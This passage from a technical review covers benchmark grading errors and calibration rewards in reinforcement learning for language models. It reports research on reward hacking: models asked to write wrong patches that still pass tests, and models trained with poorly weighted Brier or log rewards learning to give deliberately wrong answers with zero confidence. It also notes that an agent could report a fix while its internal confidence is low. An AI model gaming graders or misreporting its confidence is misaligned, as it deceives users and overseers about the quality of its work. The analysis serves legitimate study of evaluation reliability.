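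OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and investigated failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

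OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified instructions, misleading instructions and low-coverage tests. The engineers agreed with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and gave a task several labels more often than the agents did. They disagreed most about low coverage, which was the most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks when engineers assigned the labels, but for only 4.1% when agents did. Low coverage is perhaps the easiest fault to miss, because a lax test doesn't produce the failed patches and error messages that help an investigator identify an overly strict one.

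Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate of 30% may be low. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that the makers of a second version of the benchmark repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Some of those repairs may have fixed minor faults that OpenAI would not have counted.

### Incorrect patches that pass

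To find a false acceptance, someone has to think of a test that the suite lacks. Researchers first did this on a large scale with short programming exercises, which are now far too easy for leading models. One set was HumanEval, 164 Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Gupta and Joshi recount that another team multiplied the number of tests by 80 in 2023, that models' pass rates then fell by up to 28.9%, and that about 11% of the benchmark's reference solutions turned out to be wrong.

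MBPP, a similar collection, has about 3 tests per problem, while its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled solutions from a small open model and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model against the original tests and examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were definitely wrong. In many of the other cases the extra tests were at fault, because they rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow or accepted only one of several valid conventions. Zhang's first set of rules for classifying the failures had put the share of wrong programs at 69%. A larger suite is usually a better grader, but an auditor who assumes it is always right will overestimate how often the original tests accept wrong programs.

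Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong on SWE-bench Verified vary with the method. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem, so a patch can break something else and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% failed. They then had a language model write tests designed to behave differently on the agent's patch and the human one, and found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. In a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently, they judged 28.6% to be certainly incorrect. Combining these results, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

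Yu and colleagues reached a higher figure, with their strengthened tests rejecting 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents. Because a model had written the tests, the researchers checked them by hand and found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details specific to the human patch. They corrected those tests before computing the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total. The two studies tested different agents, and Yu and colleagues' tests were probably more thorough, so between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches seems a fair estimate for this benchmark.

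These are shares of passes. The false acceptance rate *a*, which is the share of wrong patches that pass, can be much higher. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the new tests, so about one in five of its passes was wrong by those tests. By the same tests, 37.8% of all its attempts were wrong, made up of the 21.2% that had failed originally and the 16.6% that had passed. So *a* was 16.6/37.8, or 44%, and it would be higher if some of the original failures were false rejections.

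Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent passed fewer than half, strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Those benchmarks measure finished agents, whereas Rajan looked at examples that developers had used to train one. SWE-smith is a collection of recorded attempts at fixing bugs that someone had inserted on purpose, and its makers kept an attempt only if the tests passed. Rajan ran 873 of the patches beside the reference fixes, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on cases that the bug report described. A reviewing model classified 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) as wrong and most of the rest as harmless, because they differed only in things like ordering or formatting. A second model classified 56 of the same 60 as wrong,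 along with another 32, which would raise the share to 10.5%. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, where one accepted patch set a browser cookie for every subdomain of a website even though the user had switched that behaviour off. No person labelled any of these cases, and Rajan didn't select the projects at random, so the figures are rough.

Rajan also asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These rates depend on the attacking model as much as on the tests, and they are weak evidence of how often an honest attempt passes by mistake. They matter more once training gives a model an incentive to look for gaps in the tests.

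### What maintainers reject

The maintainers in METR's study applied a stricter standard than any test suite's because they were deciding whether to merge each AI-written patch into the project's main code. To correct for their inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which patches people had written. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this correction, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than those based on the tests.

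The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, which may not be true. For example, a maintainer might recognise a human patch that the project had merged years earlier and approve it for that reason, which would raise the 68% and make the agents' adjusted scores too low.

A refusal to merge is also a poor measure of false acceptance, because maintainers refused some patches only for code-quality problems, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions. The objections could be small, since maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average but still turned down about a third of them.

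METR also checked for false rejections by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. These covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong. METR's sample was small and not random, so it doesn't rule out a substantial rate of false rejection on the harder tasks.

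### Answer checkers and judging models

The developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified both accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, but some other graders make mostly one of these errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which error is more common depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on the type of grader. A grader that checks only a few behaviours will miss faults elsewhere, so it tends to accept wrong solutions. A grader that requires a match with one reference tends to reject correct solutions that differ from it. Tests written by language models also often reject correct solutions. In Rajan's experiments, a model wrote tests meant to catch specific wrong patches, and 61.9% of those tests also rejected the reference patch.

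When answer checkers for mathematics err, they mostly reject correct answers, because a correct answer can take many forms and an incorrect one seldom matches the reference by accident. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on responses that GPT-4o had labelled as right or wrong. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of the right answers (*b*). This rate rose to 22% on a set of harder problems and, for one checker, to 53% on general science questions. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because only strong models can solve the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

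Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that a checker had marked wrong. The models agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with one. The checker had usually rejected them because of ordinary words in the answer or differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, not the false rejection rate, *b*. The responses came from four attempts at each of more than 250,000 problems, so if most of the other attempts passed, *b* was closer to a tenth.

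Many false rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and gave the results to four checkers. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the worst accepted 53.8%. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the answers. For one of those settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause one. These results suggest that *b* can depend on a setting that few researchers report, but the percentages are not estimates of *b*, because real models don't produce all of these variants equally often.

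One of Xin's checkers crashed on 12.7% of the answers. A training program that records a crash as a 0 turns each of those into a false rejection. The same checker also accepted some wrong answers. It accepted numerical answers that were off by up to one part in 10,000, presumably to allow for rounding, so a model that miscounted by one would pass whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

Judging models are better than rule-based checkers at recognising that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, but they more often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Judging models do better when they supplement a checker. Huang and colleagues gave small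 judging models only the answers that a checker had rejected. One of them recovered 59% of the correct answers in that group, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Graders tend to err towards acceptance, but not all do. Gupta and Joshi mention a scoring model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The test used artificially corrupted answers, which may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

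A judge's error rates also change with the work it receives. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model judged answers without seeing a reference. The judge's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. The judge wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Averages of *a* and *b* can hide differences this large, and a measurement made before training may not hold once the model has improved.

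### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof checkers rarely make mistakes, and most errors come from translating the problem into formal language. A translator can leave out a condition, drop half of a question or overlook one of Lean's conventions. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can therefore mean something else in Lean.

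*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports the results of automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of formal problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong, such as a theorem with a counterexample or one whose assumptions contradict each other. Many of the same problems appear in several versions, and some of the warnings are false alarms, so these numbers are not error rates.

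A bad translation can cause either kind of error. If the formal statement is false, even a model that understands the original problem perfectly will fail to prove it. Two proving models had scored zero on 20 problems with proven faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. If the statement is too weak, a model can pass without solving the intended problem. This happened with Problem 124 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle found a valid proof, but the formal version was easier than the question Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until the proof turned out to be trivial.

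Checking a model's answer by formal proof can be less reliable than using a crude answer checker, because errors can occur when the answer is translated into a formal statement. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that automatically translates the answer and then tries to prove the resulting statement. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with less than 1% for the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested.

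## How a Brier-style reward trains confidence when the grader is right

Suppose a grader passes every correct attempt and fails every incorrect one. No test suite is this good, but assuming a perfect grader makes it easier to see what a calibration reward teaches, apart from the effects of grading errors.

### The combined reward

Damani and colleagues have the model end each attempt by stating its confidence, *q*, as a number between 0 and 1. If *z* is the grader's verdict, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the reward is

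$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary pass-or-fail reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that attempt. A correct answer earns 1 if the model stated 100%, 0.75 if it stated 50% and 0 if it stated 0%. An incorrect answer earns −1, −0.25 and 0 at the same confidence levels.

The model has to choose *q* before it sees the verdict. If its answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the reward is 2*q* − *q*² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

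$$p(2q - q^2) - (1 - p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The last form shows the two properties that Damani and colleagues prove. The subtracted square is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Its expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model reports 70%, 0.45 if it reports 90%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. An answer with a 50% chance would earn at most 0.25 on average.

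The combined reward does change how much an improvement is worth. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the best expected reward, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, whereas a pass-or-fail reward pays 0.10 for both. So the incentive to get better at hard problems is weaker, although it never reverses. (Methods such as DeepSeek's also rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so these figures are only a rough guide to the strength of the training signal.)

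### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Other combinations can reverse the incentive to answer correctly. If a developer drops the correctness term and rewards only the Brier score, a model with a 70% chance of being right expects −0.21 when it reports 70%. It could instead write an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and get 0, the best possible score.

Keeping the correctness term doesn't always solve the problem. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt, in which the model gives its best answer and states its true chance of success. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 under all four rewards, so the model earns more by being deliberately wrong wherever the table has a negative number.

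| Reward | 30% chance of success | 50% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

When a model honestly reports its chance of success *p*, its average Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*). Doubling the penalty makes the expected reward *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The log score adds ln *q* to the reward for a correct answer and ln(1 − *q*) for an incorrect one, where *q* is the reported confidence. At a 30% chance of success, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31, and the expected reward stays negative until the chance reaches about 65%. Both the log score and the doubled Brier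 score are proper scoring rules, so using a proper rule doesn't guarantee that an honest attempt has a nonnegative expected reward.

Damani and colleagues had identified the problem with the log score in theory. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models learn to exploit it on ordinary training data. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, with each kind of reward on two collections of mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, the set of multi-paragraph questions that Damani and colleagues also used. In one version of HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs at random from each question, which sometimes took away the evidence for the answer. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

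| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with removals, easy | HotpotQA with removals, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

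With the Brier term alone, the model almost completely stopped answering correctly. With the doubled term, it lost about a sixth of its correct answers to the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half of those to the hard ones, as one would expect from a model that gives up when its chances are poor. By the end of training it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might prefer that to a guess when the evidence is missing, but a model that does it when it has a 45% chance of being right withholds many useful answers.

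Not every result in the table follows from the incentive. The doubled term eliminated correct answers on DeepMath but had almost no effect on BigMath's hard problems, where the success rate was only about a third. This may be partly because a model has to happen to try a strategy before training can reinforce it, but Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming will appear.

They also give a general condition for a safe reward. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for an incorrect one. As *c* increases, *f* has to rise at a rate (1 − *c*)*w* and *g* has to fall at a rate *cw*, where *w* may vary with *c* but is never negative. Raising the stated confidence slightly then changes the expected reward at a rate of

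$$p(1 - c)w - (1 - p)cw = (p - c)w$$

If *w* is positive, this is a gain while *c* is below *p* and a loss when *c* is above *p*, so reporting the true probability is best. The other requirement is that *f* be at least as large as *g* at zero confidence. Since *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases, a correct answer then earns at least as much reward as an incorrect one at every confidence level.

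The combined reward satisfies both requirements, since *w* = 2 throughout and both rewards start at 0. Doubling the Brier term raises *w* to 4, which is fine, but *f* then starts at −1, so a model with almost no confidence earns more for a wrong answer than for a right one. The problem comes from the size of the Brier term relative to the correctness term, so doubling both would be safe.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools such as web search, argues that even the combined reward leaves no margin between correct and incorrect answers. The worst correct answer and the best incorrect one both receive 0, which could make training sensitive to the mix of data. The paper proposes a reward that gives at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any incorrect one. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tried this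 version on mathematics. Accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 73.1% for the combined reward, so the missing margin doesn't seem to matter much there.

### Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Some exams deduct marks for wrong answers so that students leave a question blank when they are unsure. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed scoring language models the same way in a 2026 *Nature* article, which Tan and colleagues build on. A correct answer gets 1 point, an abstention gets 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold announced in advance. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. A model with a 70% chance would average −0.2, so it should abstain. In general, a model should answer when its chance of being right is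 above *t*.

The combined reward is equivalent to taking many of these exams at once, as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows. Imagine one exam for every threshold between 0 and 1. A model that states 70% submits its answer to every exam with a threshold below 70% and abstains from the others. To keep the strictest exams from dominating, multiply each exam's points by 2(1 − *t*), so that a correct answer gains 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one loses 2*t*. Adding up the exams that a model with confidence *q* enters gives

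$$\int_0^q 2(1 - t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 \quad \text{if correct}, \qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad \text{if incorrect}$$

These are the two rewards in Damani and colleagues' scheme. Unlike a single exam, it lets the user choose the confidence threshold later. Someone might run a throwaway script that has a 60% chance of working but insist on 99% for code that moves money. A model trained on one fixed penalty would only have learned to abstain at one threshold.

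Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted collection of these exams, plus a fixed bonus for being right. The weights affect the mistakes that remain after training. In their experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models, although all of these rewards favour honest reports in theory.

### What the training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate run, on 15,000 Big-Math problems. The last column gives the average calibration error on question sets that the model had not trained on. There were six of these sets for the HotpotQA run, including trivia, science and mathematics, and five for the Big-Math run.

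| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Combined | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | No training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Pass or fail | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
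| Big-Math | Combined | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and made confidence far better calibrated. Much of the improvement came from lowering the stated confidence. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% for every answer would have scored 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24. Only the last 0.03 of the drop therefore required an ability to tell good answers from bad ones. AUROC, which measures that ability, rose from chance level to 0.69, which is useful but still far from reliable sorting.

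The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. After a model was trained on HotpotQA with the Brier-style reward, its calibration error on other tasks was less than half that of a model trained with the pass-or-fail reward, but seven times its own error on HotpotQA.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt, which asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on pass-or-fail rewards, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

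Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they repeated the Big-Math training on three models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Compared with pass-or-fail training, the combined reward lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 for a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Calibration error also fell, from 0.40 to 0.22, 0.32 to 0.16 and 0.35 to 0.29, respectively. The proof shows that an ideal learner loses no accuracy, but real training runs stop well short of that ideal.

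### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the lost accuracy. When a model is overconfident, training can reduce its average confidence by making its most confident attempts rarer. But those attempts are usually also the most likely to be correct, so the calibration term works against the correctness term.

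Ma and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward and no calibration term. The model's average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%, though it still got most of the 2024 AIME competition problems wrong. The researchers measured overconfidence by averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence was too high. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363 as accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. But the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so it had become even less useful for spotting mistakes.

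To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues rewarded the two parts of each attempt separately. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward affects only the stated confidence. On five sets of mathematics problems, separate rewards gave 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the combined reward. The model trained on pass-or-fail rewards scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. When both models stated a confidence, then, the one trained on the combined reward was only about one point less accurate.

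The calibration reward in this scheme isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note. It scores the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the attempt's own result and the success rate of its group. Suppose 70% of the attempts at a problem succeed. The target is then 0.85 for correct attempts and 0.35 for incorrect ones. A model that can't tell correct attempts from incorrect ones is off by 0.21 on average if it states 70%, but by only 0.15 if it states 85%, so the reward favours overconfidence.

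That may be why the method did less well when *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the combined reward on the same model. The method was again more accurate on mathematics (72.2% against 68.2%), but its calibration error was higher (0.217 against 0.159).

### Training on code

Both of these groups also trained models on programming problems. Fan and colleagues used DeepCoder, a collection of self-contained exercises, and checked each program's correctness by running it against the problem's tests. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over four sets of programming problems. Every row except the last is also averaged over repeated runs.

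| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Pass or fail | 58.1% | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Combined reward | 55.3% | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Separate rewards | 57.6% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Direct readout (one run) | 61.4% | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Test results can teach a model to be fairly well calibrated about short programs, at least when calibration is measured with the same kind of tests. Calibration also depends on the subject of the training. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with the combined reward and then gave it programming problems, its calibration error was 0.23, about three times that of the model trained on code.

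Calibration also depends on problem difficulty. In Ma and colleagues' code experiment, a model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.04 on HumanEval+, where it solved 93% of the problems, and 0.23 on a set from LiveCodeBench, where it solved 27%. Even after calibration training, the model was evidently more overconfident on harder problems, as people are.

Each of these exercises requires a single program with well-defined input and output. None of these studies trained an agent to judge its patches to a large software project, where one attempt can involve hours of work and hundreds of tests.

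### Confidence that clusters on a few numbers

The derivation assumes that a model can state any probability, but in practice models use very few. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* and found that fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%. Wrong answers came with much the same high confidence as right ones.

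This is a problem because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards a confidence level is proportional to how often the model states that level. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a type of problem, and states 90% confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 20% in the other. The average Brier penalty is 0.65 for stating 90% and 0.16 for stating 20%. But the 20% statement has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 attempts. On average, the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each number half the time.

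Training with the combined reward therefore tends to change which confidence value the model usually gives. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model's success rate was 39% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower.

They first broaden the range of confidence levels the model states, before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with a target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result. They then select equal numbers of examples at every confidence level and fine-tune the model to imitate them. The model learns the confidence from all the examples but the reasoning only from correct ones, so it learns to express doubt about wrong answers without learning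 to produce them. With the combined reward, this preparation reduced calibration error on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086, raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, and raised accuracy by two points. On general questions, calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.18. Four other calibration rewards also worked better with the preparation.

Preparing a model with examples can reduce its accuracy. Damani and colleagues briefly prepared a model with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on tasks other than mathematics fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Wang and colleagues saw no such loss, possibly because they used the model's own answers.

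Rodriguez and Rohrbach examine how the clustering affects a user who wants to accept as many answers as possible with no more than 5% of them wrong. With the combined reward, their model got 73.1% of its mathematics answers right, but the user could accept only 0.8% of the answers because too many wrong ones had the same top confidence as the right ones. In Fan and colleagues' runs, however, a user could accept about half of the mathematics answers at a similar error rate.

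Over many attempts with a 70% chance of success, a Brier-style reward pushes confidence towards 70%, as the derivation shows. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute the clustering of confidence near 0% and 100% to the reward because it pushes confidence towards 100% for correct answers and 0% for incorrect ones, but that describes only a single attempt. The way the model learns is a better explanation for the clustering.

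Their alternative may help anyway, because it trains the order of the answers directly. For each of several error tolerances, such as 5%, the training program pools answers to many questions and finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within the tolerance. It rewards correct answers above the threshold and incorrect answers below it, and penalises the reverse. Another reward encourages the model to vary its confidence numbers. The share of mathematics answers that a user could accept at 5% risk rose to 42.4%, with accuracy unchanged. The threshold reward alone doesn't favour true probabilities, so a developer might need to rescale the numbers before anyone could read 80% as four chances in five.

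### Confidence without a spoken number

Fan and colleagues argue that the problem is making the model write its confidence as text. A model picks its words partly at random, so it might say 60% one time and 80% the next about the same work. Its average Brier penalty is then 0.01 higher than if it always said 70%. A written number also gives the training program little guidance. A bad score for "90%" doesn't show which number would have been better until the model tries others.

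A model's written confidence score leaves out some useful information. The model assigns a probability to every digit it might write next, and Fan and colleagues calculated an average confidence from those probabilities instead of using the digit the model chose. For a model trained on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards, this raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training.

Their own method, CREDO, adds two special symbols to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After an attempt, the program reads the probability of each symbol as the next one. If these are 6% and 2%, the confidence is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. Because this number varies smoothly with the model's weights, the program can calculate how to adjust the weights to reduce the squared error, without waiting for a better number to come up by chance. CREDO also counts confident mistakes and unexpected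 successes more heavily in training. Without this weighting, accuracy on code fell from 61.4% to 57.2%.

On code, CREDO's finer scale offered users 932 possible thresholds, compared with only 10 or 12 for models trained with the combined reward or with separate rewards. The models trained with separate rewards gave their highest confidence to half of all answers, so a user who wanted to accept only the best fifth could not identify it.

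Like the method with separate rewards, CREDO trains confidence towards a target halfway between an attempt's own result and its group's success rate. This makes the target less noisy but pulls confidence towards the average for the question. If half of the attempts at a problem succeed and one attempt has a 90% chance, the model learns to report about 73% for that attempt.

Direct training accounts for most of the improvement. When Fan and colleagues kept the two symbols but trained them only through a reward, calibration error on code was 0.19 instead of 0.05. They also trained a small separate predictor on top of a model that had received only pass-or-fail rewards. This simpler option did surprisingly well on mathematics, with a calibration error of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.17 and 0.84 for the combined reward in a matching run.

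Damani and colleagues' results are less favourable to separate predictors. They trained a second full-sized model to judge the first one's answers. It distinguished correct from incorrect mathematics answers better than the model trained with the combined reward, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But after training on HotpotQA, it did worse on unfamiliar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68. They suggest that a model judging its own work can draw on what it used to solve the problem.

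A readout or a separate predictor's output is available only to people with access to the model's internals, or to customers whose provider shares the number. Neither constrains what the model writes. CREDO's training doesn't check that the readout agrees with the model's report to the user, so an agent could write that a bug is fixed while its readout was 30%.

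## What confidence learns from a grader that errs

A calibration reward can teach a model its true chance of success only if the grader's verdicts are correct. Suppose an agent fixes bugs in a project whose test suite passes 20% of wrong patches (*a* = 0.20) and fails 5% of correct ones (*b* = 0.05). If a patch has a 50% chance of being correct, the agent earns the most reward, on average, by stating 57.5% confidence.

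### The chance of a pass

The patch can pass in two ways. It may be correct and accepted, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, or wrong and accepted anyway, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Together these make 0.575. For work with a true chance *p* of being correct, the chance of a pass, written π, is

$$\pi = p(1 - b) + (1 - p)a = a + (1 - a - b)p$$

The truth affects the reward only through the verdict, so the earlier derivation still works with π in place of *p*. The expected reward for stating a confidence *q* is π² − (*q* − π)², which is highest at *q* = π. The proof by Damani and colleagues still holds if "success" means passing the grader.

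This would happen with any proper scoring rule. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, make the same point about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. If some training labels are wrong, a proper score pulls the classifier towards the probability of the label rather than that of the true category. The formula for π also comes from research on noisy labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive it in a more general form that lets the error rates differ from case to case.

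An agent that honestly reported *p* would lose (π − *p*)² in expected reward because the grader is faulty. Tan and colleagues call this kind of loss a miscalibration penalty, but they assume that the grader is always right, so in their setting it applies to agents that misstate their chances.

| True chance of being correct | Best-paid report | Reward lost by reporting the true chance |
|---|---|---|
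| 10% | 27.5% | 0.031 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 0.006 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 0.001 |

The report is too high for weak work and too low for strong work. The gap between the report and the truth is *a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*, which is zero at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 80% here. This crossover depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. A suite with *a* = 4% and *b* = 1% would have the same crossover, but its reports would be off by at most 4 points, compared with 20 for the suite in the table.

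Training probably distorts low confidence more reliably than high confidence, because the incentive to misreport is much stronger when confidence is low. For a patch with a 10% chance of being correct, the best possible expected reward is 0.076, and an honest report earns 0.031 less. For a patch with a 90% chance, an honest report loses less than a thousandth of the best possible expected reward.

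The reports also cover a narrower range, from 20% for work that is certainly wrong to 95% for work that is certainly right. Someone who requires 99% confidence before running code that moves money would never get it, however good the code.

The agent still does best by submitting the patch most likely to be correct as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, because π then rises with *p*. This assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every patch it could submit. If *a* + *b* equals 1, correct and incorrect patches pass equally often, and the agent learns to state the same confidence for every patch.

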